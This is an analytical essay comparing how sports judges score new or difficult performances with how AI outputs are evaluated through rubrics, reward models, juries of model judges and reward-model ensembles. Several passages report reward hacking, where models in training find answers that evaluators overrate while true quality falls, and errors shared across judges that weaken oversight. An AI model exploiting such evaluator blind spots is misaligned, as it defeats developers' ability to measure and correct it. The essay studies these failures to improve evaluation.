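The 2026 evidence is mixed. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade law exams, concludes that a task-specific rubric does more than anything else to bring model graders into line with human ones. Human graders can disagree widely without one. In one German study from the review, 15 or 16 people marked each exam script with a sample solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest grades were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. In a small test in *iRULER* (2026), two writing tutors' essay scores matched a model's more closely when the model had a rubric (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when it didn't (0.76).

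*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a larger experiment. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality, labeled excellent, good and intermediate. Then 51 practicing lawyers evaluated the answers. For some tasks a lawyer scored each answer with an expert-written rubric, and for others the lawyer picked the better of two answers.

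Rankings from the comparisons matched the intended order of the three levels with an average rank correlation of 0.908, versus only 0.150 for rankings from the rubrics. The gap looks larger than it is because, with three levels, swapping two neighbors cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5. In individual judgments, the lawyers favored the better answer in 66.9% of pairs when comparing and 54.2% when using the rubric. Comparing also took less than half as long.

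Length explains much of this. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues produced new pairs in which the better answer was shorter. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' success beyond chance was associated with length. If that holds for all the pairs, the lawyers' success rate without the effect of length would be about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. The comparison is rough because length may have helped the rubric scores too, and a more thorough legal answer often has to be longer. I would still be wary of concluding from this study that comparisons are much better than rubrics.

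However, the rubrics often missed differences in quality. Yang and colleagues compared answers in which they had varied qualities such as analytical depth and nuance, and on single criteria the answers got the same mark about three-quarters of the time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics in AI, reports more generally that checklists separate poor answers from acceptable ones well, but are less precise between good and excellent. This is similar to the trouble with the perfect 10, because a checklist can't separate two answers that both meet every criterion.

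More detail doesn't always help either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that rewriting rubrics to make them clearer increased agreement among model judges but not their agreement with people. It also cites research in which examples and added context tended to help model graders match human scores, while more complex rubrics hurt. And some tasks remain a matter of taste under any rubric. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people used the same rubrics to score images, outreach messages and invented acronyms, and their scores correlated at only 0.30 on average.

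A rubric shows what a lawyer thought was missing from an answer, while a comparison shows only which answer the lawyer preferred. Someone who needs to explain or challenge a grade will therefore want the rubric, even if it ranks answers less well.

### Who can write the rubric when nobody knows what excellent work looks like?

All the good rubrics so far came from people who knew what good work looked like. Gymnastics officials had seen the vaults in their table, and the scientists who helped with PaperBench had done the research that the models were trying to reproduce. Starace and colleagues still found it hard to train other people to write equally good rubrics, and the models of early 2025 could not write reliable ones by themselves.

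In Gunjal and colleagues' table, rubrics improved training even when their writer had no reference answer. But the models that wrote those rubrics were much stronger than the one in training, so they probably already knew good answers to many of the questions. When evaluators cannot produce the AI's output themselves, the rubric writer would be weaker than the model it is helping to train, and this experiment provides little evidence about that case.

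There is evidence that rubrics do harm when their writer misses what matters. Chen and colleagues describe a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers in which model judges were 27% more accurate on average with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. The models' rubrics tended to focus on features such as format and length. In another test, carelessly generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 42.9%, from 55.6% with no rubric.

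A rubric based on a reference answer could also easily penalize a good but unexpected solution for leaving out steps it doesn't need. German law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution wrong just because it differs from the model answer. Nagl found no study that had tested whether automatic graders of legal answers follow this rule.

A rubric can list faults instead of virtues, as gymnastics does for execution. Chen and colleagues describe a training method that counts an answer's errors, for tasks that have many good answers. The idea is that people can often say what would be wrong with an answer even when they can't say what the best one would be. But counting faults isn't enough on its own. Without a difficulty score, the safest gymnastics routine would be a very easy one, and an AI system that only lost points for errors would similarly learn to say as little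 as possible. The evaluator also has to know which errors to look for. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%, perhaps because the model that wrote the pitfalls was bad at predicting what would go wrong.

The other approach is to write the criteria after seeing the work, as the FIG did in its newsletter. Some of the training methods in Chen and colleagues' survey do this continually, comparing new outputs with older ones and turning the differences into new criteria. This could keep a rubric up to date with an improving model. But someone still has to recognize which of two unfamiliar outputs is better before anyone has worked out why. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment picked the better answer in about two-thirds of pairs, on the kind of work they do for a living, and the better answer was often the longer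 one.

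## How do sports score a move nobody has done before?

Athletes sometimes attempt moves that nobody has landed in competition, and officials still have to score them within minutes. In diving, officials calculate the difficulty of a new dive with a formula. In gymnastics, a committee sets a value in advance, and in snowboarding, the judges consider the new trick when they score the whole run.

### Adding up the parts of a dive

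A dive's score is the total of the judges' counted marks multiplied by the dive's degree of difficulty (DD). World Aquatics' *Competition Regulations* (2024) gives the formula for this number:

$$DD = A + B + C + D + E$$

In the formula, A depends on the number of somersaults, B on the position of the body, C on the twists and D on the approach, meaning the direction of the take-off. E covers the entry and adds to the total if the diver can't see the water before reaching it. Most of these values come from tables that differ between the springboard and the platform. World Aquatics' *Major Changes to the Competition Regulations (Sport)* (2026), a summary of that February's new rules, mentions no change to the formula.

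Here is the calculation for two dives from the 10-metre platform, both with 4½ somersaults in a tuck. In a reverse dive, the diver takes off facing the water but rotates backward.

| Part | Forward dive | Reverse dive |
|---|---|---|
| A. Somersaults (4½) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B. Position (tuck) | 0 | 0.3 |
| C. Twists (none) | 0 | 0 |
| D. Approach | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| E. Entry | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Degree of difficulty** | **3.7** | **4.5** |

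Cassiel Rousseau of Australia won the 2023 world title with the forward dive. World Aquatics' *China's golden streak snapped as Cassiel Rousseau wins 10m platform* reports that the dive scored 98.05, so the marks that counted must have added up to 26.5 (26.5 × 3.7 = 98.05). The same marks for the reverse dive would have scored 119.25.

Under World Aquatics' *Diving Competition Regulations* (2024), a dive that isn't on the published list needs no special meeting, because it gets its difficulty from the formula when someone uses it in competition. Divers normally submit their list of dives at least 24 hours before the event, so the judges know which dives to expect.

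The formula still depends on human judgment, because a technical committee chose the value of each part. The committee also made corrections where simply adding the parts would presumably have given the wrong difficulty. On the platform, 3½ twists add 1.7 to a backward dive with up to two somersaults, but only 1.5 to one with 2½ to 3½ somersaults. The tables have dashes instead of values for combinations that are "currently" impossible, such as three somersaults with the body straight. So the formula works for new combinations of familiar parts, but somebody has to extend the tables before it can cover a new part.

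The formula also leaves judges the harder job of scoring execution. High diving, which uses much taller platforms, has a similar six-part formula in the 2022 *High Diving Technical Rules* of FINA (now World Aquatics). In May 2023 the British diver Aidan Heslop performed a backward dive with four somersaults and four twists, which nobody had done in competition. World Aquatics' *2023 in review* gives its difficulty as 6.6, which is 0.4 more than the previous hardest dive on the tour. But the judges gave it middling marks, and Heslop left it out of his next two Red Bull events, according to World Aquatics' *High diving's next gen has arrived*. Perhaps he didn't do it very well, or perhaps the judges failed to recognize good execution in a dive they had never seen, and a formula for difficulty can't help anyone decide which.

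### Setting a value in advance

A gymnast who wants a new element named after her has to submit it to the FIG's technical committee and then land it at a major competition, as Popsugar's *Simone Biles Shouldn't Be Penalized For Doing Incredible Gymnastics* explains. The committee gives the element a letter, which at the time of the dispute over Biles ranged from A (0.1 points) to J (1 point). New elements then go into the Code of Points. The FIG's March 2026 newsletter announced an edition updated with the new elements from 2025, including one that Zhang Yihan of China performed on the uneven bars.

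In 2019 Simone Biles submitted a dismount from the balance beam with two somersaults and two twists. The version with one twist was rated G, worth 0.7 points. *Fact check*, an article on the Olympics website, reports that no gymnast had tried to add another twist since the 1980s. American officials had provisionally rated the new dismount I, worth 0.9, but the FIG's committee rated it H, worth 0.8.

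Balance Beam Situation's *Double-Twisting Double Tuck (Biles)* compares the value of the second twist on the beam with its value on other apparatus. Adding the twist raised the skill's value by two tenths on the bars (from D to F) and three tenths on the floor (from E to H), but by only one tenth on the beam. A gymnast would hardly expect the twist to be worth less on a beam ten centimetres wide, though there may be good reasons for the difference.

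The FIG's committee defended the grading by citing the added risk of landing double somersaults off the beam, including the possibility of landing on the neck. Fox Sports' *Gymnastics body says risk affected Biles dismount grading* adds that the FIG sometimes gives dangerous elements fewer points to encourage gymnasts to choose safer ones.

A gymnast loses a full point for a fall, so (ignoring other deductions) adding a second twist for an extra tenth is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of falling by less than 10 percentage points. If the dismount had been rated an I, the extra two tenths would have justified an increase of up to 20 percentage points. The lower value therefore gives a less reliable gymnast a reason to stay with one twist.

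USA Gymnastics replied that skill should get "the value that it merits", as Vyas (2019) reported in *Governing body defends Biles dismount grading, U.S. unhappy*. The objection has some force because the committee also applied the discount to the one gymnast who had shown she could do the dismount. Even if the FIG was right about incentives, the H could be a poor measure of difficulty, because the committee used one letter both to measure difficulty and to discourage attempts. Nobody outside the committee could tell how much of the value was a safety discount. Diving separates difficulty from safety better, since its formula has no term for danger and the referee assesses whether a dive is unsafe.

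A committee can later correct the difficulty values it assigns. The women's code for 2025–2028 raised the values of some existing elements by a tenth of a point and lowered others, according to *FIG Women's Gymnastics Code changes*, a post on a coaching blog. But these revisions are slow, and they can't restore points an athlete lost in an earlier competition.

Figure skating had a point value for the quadruple Axel, a jump of four and a half turns, years before anybody landed one. A contributor to the fan forum thread *Why is the quad Axel so undervalued?* dates the current values of quadruple jumps to the 2018–19 season. Yuzuru Hanyu fell attempting the jump at the 2022 Winter Olympics. When Ilia Malinin landed the first one later that year, he received its full listed value of 12.50 points, plus 1.00 from the judges, NBC Sports reported.

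So the judges had no difficulty value to invent on the night, but whoever set the 12.50 had never seen a successful attempt. It is only a point more than the 11.50 for a quadruple Lutz. Suppose a skater lands the Lutz nine times out of ten and falls on the tenth. If every clean jump gets a neutral grade and every fall loses half the base value, the Lutz earns 0.9 × 11.50 + 0.1 × 5.75 = 10.93 points on average. The skater would have to land the Axel about 75% of the time to do as well:

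$$12.50p + 6.25(1-p) = 10.93 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.75$$

Only Malinin had ever landed the jump, and he later dropped it for a season. In *Ilia Malinin on his rise in skating, how Uno Shoma fuels him*, he said that its base value was "not where it should be" and that the risk wasn't worth the reward. Whether 12.50 is too low depends on what the value is for. It may be a fair estimate of how much harder the jump is but still be too low to persuade the only skater who can land it to include it in his program.

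### One mark for the whole run

Halfpipe snowboarders get one mark out of 100 for a whole run. In the 2022 Olympic final, Ayumu Hirano of Japan performed a triple cork, which AP's *Hirano wins Olympic gold and saves snowboarding from a mess* (2022) describes as roughly three head-over-heels spins while twisting. He had landed the first one in a halfpipe competition only two months earlier, according to NBC Olympics' *Ayumu Hirano lands triple cork 1440*.

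Ayumu Hirano's second run, which included the triple cork, scored 91.75, which put him behind Scotty James of Australia, who had 92.50. NBC New York's *Ayumu Hirano overcomes controversial score to win halfpipe gold* reported that the television analyst Todd Richards called the run the best anyone had ever done in a halfpipe and said the judges had "grenaded all their credibility". In the third round, Hirano did what NBC Olympics described as an even cleaner version of the same run, scored 96.00 and won.

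The judges may have been right both times. James's run could have been good enough to beat a harder one with small flaws, and cleaner riding could explain the extra 4.25 points. The judges may also have undervalued the triple cork at first and then changed their minds, perhaps after hearing the crowd. The published scores don't show which explanation is correct. In skating or diving, the same tricks would normally have received the same difficulty score both times, so critics could have looked for the whole difference in the execution marks. Hirano wanted something similar, and Eurosport quotes him as asking for "sound standards" and an examination of what the judges had been looking at.

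An advantage of an overall mark is that judges can reward a new trick immediately, without a table of values. They only have to decide which run was better that day, not what a triple cork is worth in general. But critics of Hirano's score thought the judges got that decision wrong.

### Would these methods work on AI output?

Like diving's formula, the rubric rewards in the previous section add up separate parts. This method should work for an unfamiliar answer if its parts are familiar and matter independently. For example, someone can still check the cost and duration of a travel plan with an unusual route. The method works badly when the parts depend on each other. A program can have ten good functions and still fail because two of them use different units.

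A committee would suit a new kind of behavior with high stakes, such as an AI system that starts repairing software by rewriting parts it wasn't asked to touch. Experts could discuss whether they want more of this behavior before training rewards it. To avoid the FIG's mistake, they should record the quality of the repair separately from the danger of the method. If raters simply give a clever but risky repair a lower score, the reward model may learn that the repair was bad work. Training eventually needs a single number, but keeping two records lets developers change how much each one counts.

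In practice, somebody has to notice a new behavior before anyone can decide how to score it. Biles submitted her dismount because she wanted credit for it, and Heslop could name his dive in advance. An AI system usually doesn't indicate that its answer contains something new, and it may produce thousands of answers in the time a committee takes to discuss one. Developers could ask the model to point out unusual methods, but this would work only if the model reported them honestly and could predict what people find unusual.

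The remaining option is to judge by overall impression, which is close to what raters do in ordinary human feedback training. Raters can reach a verdict on any output this way, but even experts can be wrong about unfamiliar work in their own field.

### When the outcome corrects the experts

The best-known example is from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Professional commentators initially thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, according to a ten-year retrospective by Google DeepMind (2026), but the move proved decisive about a hundred moves later. *What was so great about Move 37?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the main commentator on a televised game is normally about as strong as the players.

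Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, said the move went against all conventional teaching. On Google Arts & Culture, he says AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it. That number was an estimate of how people play and had little to do with whether the move was good. A rater who relies on what good players normally do will confuse how likely a move is with how good it is exactly when the output is better than usual.

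AlphaGo learned first from expert games and then by playing against itself, where its score came from wins and losses and didn't depend on anyone's opinion of its moves. If people had rated the moves one by one, they would probably have marked down move 37, and training would have made such moves rarer. This doesn't mean evaluators should give strange output the benefit of the doubt. Move 37 became famous because the doubters were wrong, and odd moves that really were mistakes don't get the same attention.

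Mathematics now has a test like this for proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked it.

In such a check, a program tests whether each step of the proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, and it rejects the proof if any step fails. The result does not depend on how strange the argument is or whether any mathematician finds it convincing. This makes it much less likely that an error in a long proof will be missed. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

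A proof checker, though, can confirm only that a theorem follows from its assumptions. Mathematicians still have to decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

Most AI output has no equivalent of a finished game or a proof checker. Tests can catch many faults in a program, but only in situations someone thought to test. Legal advice may never lead to a clear result.

### Reward models on unfamiliar outputs

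Where no such test exists, the score during training often comes from a reward model. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the more strongly developers optimize a model against this score, the more often it may produce answers unlike the ones people rated. The book calls the resulting loss of accuracy a reward-model generalization gap. Sports judges rarely see new moves, but in AI training the search for a higher score itself pushes the system toward unfamiliar output, as it did with the Pong agent in the first section.

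*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that reward models often fail to generalize to unfamiliar data. In one experiment, a reward model was right 72.3% of the time when both the questions and the answers resembled its training data, and its accuracy was very sensitive to changes in the kind of answer. Even ordinary answers can cause errors if they differ from the training data. For example, a reward model that has learned from the long answers of one model family can be less accurate on the shorter, more structured answers of another. Similarly, a reward model trained on intermediate mathematics may do worse on advanced problems.

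*SoliReward* (2025) provides a counterexample from video. It tested how well a reward model could judge whether the physics in generated videos looked plausible and whether bodies were deformed. The model scored 78.48% on videos held back from its own dataset and 80.08% on videos from leading generators such as Google's Veo 3. One set may have been easier to judge than the other, so this doesn't rule out some loss on unfamiliar videos. But it makes sense that the skill carried over, because a hand with six fingers is wrong no matter which model drew it. A new method in a proof, on the other hand, may need a new way of checking.

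Good results on standard tests can also be misleading. *OpenReward* (2025) found that the training data of several reward models overlapped substantially with RewardBench, a common test for them. A high score there may partly reflect questions the model has already seen, while a developer needs to know how well it judges unfamiliar output.

Writing the criteria down doesn't solve the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubric scores to train a model on medical questions, then tested it during training on HealthBench-Hard, which was outside its training data. The paper compared a proxy score with a "gold" score, which it treated as the true quality. Both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and was lower by step 600, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

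A developer who watched only the training reward would have seen nothing wrong, since it averaged 98.0% in medicine and 94.8% in science over the last 200 steps. The spread of the scores may be a better warning sign. The 2025 survey describes experiments in which reward models' scores were much more spread out on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Developers could use an unusual spread to decide which batches of output to send to experts, much as the FIG learns of a new move when a gymnast submits it. This would still miss new outputs that a reward model scores consistently but wrongly.

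## What do panels and trimmed averages protect against?

Even an expert can misjudge a performance, so judged sports usually use a panel. They usually drop the highest and lowest marks and average the rest. AI developers do something similar when they collect several human ratings for one output, or combine scores from several model judges or reward models. Averaging greatly reduces the effect of mistakes that differ between evaluators, but it hardly helps with a mistake they all make.

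### Why nine judges are better than one

Think of each judge's mark as the score that the rules call for plus an error. Some judges err upward and others downward, so the errors partly cancel in the average. Suppose that the errors are independent, meaning that one judge's error is no help in predicting another's, and that their typical size (the standard deviation) is $\sigma$. Then the average of $n$ marks has a typical error of

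$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Liu and Shen calculated the total score that each skating judge's marks would have produced alone. In men's free skates, the standard deviation of these totals within a panel was 4.76 points. If all of this variation were independent error, the average of nine judges would typically be off by 4.76/3 = 1.6 points. Halving that error would take 36 judges.

An honest panel can therefore still get a close result wrong. Liu and Shen simulated the 2026 Olympic events with unbiased judges whose marks differed only at random. The champion changed in 32–34% of the simulated ice dance events and 14–19% of the women's events.

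Independence matters more than numbers. If nine judges all have the same blocked view of a gymnast's knees, their average will miss the bent leg too. More generally, if the correlation between any two judges' errors is $\rho$ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), a panel of $n$ is only as precise as a smaller panel of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.2, nine judges are worth about 3.5, and even a stadium full of them would be worth no more than five (1/0.2).

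Skating has errors of this kind. Skaters get higher marks when they compete at home, and Liu and Shen found that the guest judges add more to this bonus than the home country's judge does, so most of the panel errs in the same direction. They also found that a skater's total was higher, by about 0.4% of a top score, when the technical controller, who supervises the technical panel, came from the skater's country. The technical panel's calls go into every judge's score before the scores are averaged, so adding more judges wouldn't reduce this effect.

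### One generous judge

A trimmed mean can drop several marks from each end. With one dropped at each end, as in skating, the formula is

$$T = \frac{x_{(2)} + x_{(3)} + \dots + x_{(n-1)}}{n-2},$$

where $x_{(1)}$ is the lowest mark and $x_{(n)}$ the highest.

Suppose eight judges give a skater 8.00, 8.25, 8.25, 8.50, 8.50, 8.50, 8.75 and 9.00 for composition. The ninth judge thinks the program deserves 8.50 but wants to help the skater. The table shows what happens as this judge raises the score above 8.50.

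| Added to the ninth mark | Plain average | Change | Trimmed mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.472 | | 8.464 | |
| 0.25 | 8.500 | +0.028 | 8.500 | +0.036 |
| 0.50 | 8.528 | +0.056 | 8.536 | +0.071 |
| 0.75 | 8.556 | +0.083 | 8.536 | +0.071 |
| 1.50 | 8.639 | +0.167 | 8.536 | +0.071 |

Adding a quarter or half a point to one mark moves the trimmed mean more than it moves the plain average, because the inflated mark isn't dropped and each remaining mark counts for a seventh of the result instead of a ninth. Adding more than half a point doesn't raise the trimmed mean any further. A mark of 10.00 is dropped, but it still helps the skater because the 9.00 that would otherwise have been dropped now counts.

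Trimming caps the effect of a large bias but lets a small one through. In this panel, it protects better than a plain average only if the judge adds at least three-quarters of a point.

### How much bias gets through on average?

The ninth judge in the example started in the middle of the panel. A judge whose honest mark was already the highest would gain nothing by raising it. Liu and Shen therefore averaged over all the possibilities. In their model, nine judges' marks vary independently around the deserved score, following a bell curve, and one judge adds a premium $a$ for a compatriot. The pass-through is the effect on the expected trimmed mean, divided by the effect on a plain average:

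$$\pi(a) = \frac{E[T(a)] - E[T(0)]}{a/9}.$$

For a tiny premium, the pass-through is 100%. The judge's mark has a 7/9 chance of being kept, but a kept mark counts for 1/7 of the average instead of 1/9, so the two effects cancel exactly (7/9 × 9/7 = 1). As the premium grows, the judge's mark is more often the highest and is dropped, so the pass-through falls.

Real premiums are small compared with the ordinary disagreement between judges. For the median judge in Liu and Shen's data, trimming leaves about 97% of the premium in place. For a judge at the 95th percentile of bias, it still leaves 87.5%. Even among judges the ISU investigated for national bias, trimming removes a substantial share only in the most extreme cases.

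The model also implies that one judge, however many points they add, can't raise the expected trimmed mean by more than about 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly one point in a men's free skate. This limit helps protect against a typing error or a blatant attempt to fix the result, but it does little about everyday favoritism.

In their model, Liu and Shen simplified the real rules by trimming the judges' totals instead of trimming each element and each program mark separately. They compared the two methods on the 2026 Olympic results and got the same winner from both in all 16 segments.

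### Judges who know that their marks can be dropped

All of this assumes that judges mark the same way with or without trimming, which Krumer and colleagues tested in freeski halfpipe. Until 2018, a run's score was the average of all five judges' marks. From the 2018–19 season, there were six judges (occasionally seven), and the highest and lowest marks were dropped. The researchers collected 29,383 marks for 5,305 runs from before and after the change, and compared each judge's mark for a compatriot with the other judges' marks for the same run.

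Before trimming was introduced, judges gave compatriots an average of 0.365 points more than their colleagues did, on the 100-point scale. Afterwards the premium was 0.125 points, a fall of 66%. These figures include every mark the judges gave, even those later dropped, so the arithmetic of trimming can't have caused the fall. The larger panel could have caused a little of it, but Krumer and colleagues calculated that an extra judge could shrink the measured premium by 20% at most.

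Trimming may have this effect because the results sheet shows which marks were dropped, which gives a judge who wants to look fair a reason to avoid extreme marks. A judge who only wants a compatriot to win should still give the highest mark, since even a dropped mark can help. Krumer and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment in which people reported their preferences more honestly when the group used the median, the most extreme form of trimming, than when it used a plain average.

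The drop in the premium from 0.365 to 0.125 is weaker evidence than it looks. The premium was statistically significant before the change and not after it, but the difference between the two periods was not significant. The estimated change is −0.240 with a standard error of 0.168, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of almost 0.6 points to a slight rise. In the men's finals, the premium fell from 0.635 to 0.105, and that change was significant. In the women's finals, it barely moved (0.477 to 0.468), though that estimate is very imprecise.

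About a year later, freeski officials also began receiving an automatic alert when judges' scores were far apart. The compatriot premium in figure skating fell in 2018–19 too, according to Liu and Shen, even though skating had been trimming its marks for years. Something other than trimming can evidently make judges more careful, and the freeski study has no comparison sport to rule out such a cause.

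The two studies are compatible. Liu and Shen hold a judge's bias fixed and calculate how much of it reaches the score, while Krumer and colleagues measure the bias itself. One judge's effect on the result is the premium times the pass-through, divided by the size of the panel. In freeski that was 0.365/5 = 0.073 points before the change. If the judges' bias had stayed the same, the new panel of six would have lowered it only to about 0.06, because trimming removes almost none of a premium this small. With the smaller premium that Krumer and colleagues found after the change, it was about 0.02. If their estimates are right, trimming worked mainly by changing how judges behaved, and hardly at all by removing their bias from the score.

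### Can a sport trim too much?

Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, concluded that ski jumping and especially figure skating discarded too many marks. Until 2002, figure skating ranked competitors by the median of the judges' rankings, so a skater whom five of nine judges ranked first would win even if the other four ranked them last.

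Most of the dropped marks are honest and contain information. If judges' errors follow a bell curve, the median of nine marks is only about as precise as the plain average of six. Dropping only the highest and lowest marks, as skating does now, loses much less information.

The median also makes manipulation easier for a corrupt majority. Zitzewitz (2012) explains in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* that it protects strongly against a minority of judges but may encourage a majority to manipulate the result. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five judges allegedly agreed in advance to place a Russian pair first. Five was the minimum they needed, so the strength of the other four judges' opinions made no difference.

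After that scandal, skating switched to a trimmed mean and began dropping some judges' marks at random, typically three out of 12. The ISU argued that a coalition would then need more members to be sure of success. But *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) notes that the average of nine randomly chosen marks is essentially the average of all 12 plus a random number. At the 2006 World Championships, the silver and bronze medallists in pairs would have swapped places if every judge's marks had been eligible to count.

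Trimming may also push judges toward agreement for its own sake. *Extreme Sports Evaluation* (Lee, 2004) found that skating judges adjusted their scores to reach a certain level of agreement with the panel, and estimated that this removed at least 14% of the information in their marks. When judges shade their marks toward what they expect colleagues to give, the marks are no longer independent, so the panel becomes less reliable even though the agreement makes it look more reliable.

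In freeski, the spread of marks changed little, so the same clustering probably doesn't explain why judges there stopped favoring compatriots. In men's runs with a compatriot on the panel, the standard deviation among the other judges was 2.01 points before trimming and 2.07 after, and the women's figures were similarly stable.

### Nine models, two votes

A panel of skating judges is expensive, but a developer can put the same question to nine models for very little money. Researchers call a group of models used this way a jury of model judges, and they hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

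*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth

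$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the jury was unanimous, it was still wrong 9.1% of the time. With independent errors, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

The jury's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a jury of equally accurate but independent models. On two similar datasets, the best member clearly beat the jury, but a developer needs some correct answers to identify that member. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate models, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap.

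Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with people. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered the number for the full set, to 1.94.

Groups of ten people did better, with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective judges across the three datasets. But this comparison favors people, because the same crowd's most common answer defined what was correct. A mistake that most people made would have counted as the right answer.

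### Do better models make more independent mistakes?

AI models seem to make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found this even after adjusting for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply by being right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more closely correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

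The trend has continued in newer systems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs from a standard test of reward models. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies didn't help much, since errors were about as correlated between strong models from different developers (0.42 on average) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

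The correlation may arise because the strong models fail only on the hardest questions, which would be hard for anyone. Hossain and colleagues checked this by adjusting for how difficult each question was for a group of weaker models, and the correlation hardly changed. But that measure may miss what makes a question hard for a strong model, so the cause is still unclear.

Mixing strong and weak models produced more independent errors. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. A diverse panel of mediocre judges can therefore be less accurate than a few good judges that make similar errors. On a second set of questions, about safety, the strong models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel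 did better than they did, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

Shared errors also make developers overconfident when they compare two systems. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses by having ten models each vote on 100 questions, for 1,000 votes in total. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of repeated samples when they treated the votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each question once.

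Panels can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shopping products, estimated that its 21 model judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), groups of three different models had about a third less bias than single models when rating sentiment and toxicity. In *SLMJury* (2026), however, the best three-model panel was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 89.55%. The gain probably depends on how much the models' errors differ, which developers can only learn by testing the models on questions with trusted answers.

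### When training goes looking for the error

Developers also build panels of reward models, usually called ensembles. They train several reward models, often from different random starting points, and average their scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this to reduce reward hacking. If the averaged score is closer to the true quality, more of a model's improvement during training will be real.

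Averaging has more to protect against in AI training than in sport. A skater performs once, and the panel marks that performance. A model in training produces a huge number of outputs, and the training process favors the ones that score highest, whether because they are good or because the reward models overrate them.

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 equally good answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If a single reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, it will overrate the winning answer by about 3.2 points on average. Averaging the scores of 100 reward models with independent errors would reduce this to 0.3 points. But if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average will still overrate the winner by 2.3 points, and adding more models will barely reduce the error.

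This fits the results of *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), in which researchers trained a model on the verdicts of several evaluator models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Scores fluctuated less during training with several evaluators than with one. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising, as had also happened with a single evaluator. The model had apparently found wrong answers that all the evaluators scored highly.

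Disagreement among the judges in an ensemble can help detect errors peculiar to individual judges, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that it carries no information about an error they all share. This problem is likely to be worst on responses unlike those in the judges' training data, where all of them may make consistent errors, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025).

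The same paper describes two more cautious ways of using an ensemble. One lowers an output's score when the reward models disagree about it, and the other uses the lowest score any of them gives. The second is nearly the reverse of trimming, since it relies entirely on a score that a trimmed mean would throw away.

### The evaluator who saw the flaw

The lowest mark may be worth considering. In the freeski results that Krumer and colleagues reproduce, six judges gave one run 60, 58, 56, 53, 60 and 42. The rules required dropping the 42 and one 60, which left an average of 56.75. The sixth judge may have been too harsh or may have seen a mistake that the others missed, but the score would be the same either way.

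A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores, so it can discard the score of the only judge who noticed a mistake. In freeski this hardly matters, because one missed mistake changes a run's score by a few points. It matters much more for a proof. Suppose nine evaluators mark a proof out of 10. Four give it 8, four give it 9, and the last finds a fatal gap and gives it 0. Dropping the 0 and one of the 9s leaves a mean of 59/7, or about 8.43. The result would have been the same if the last evaluator had missed the gap and given the proof an 8.

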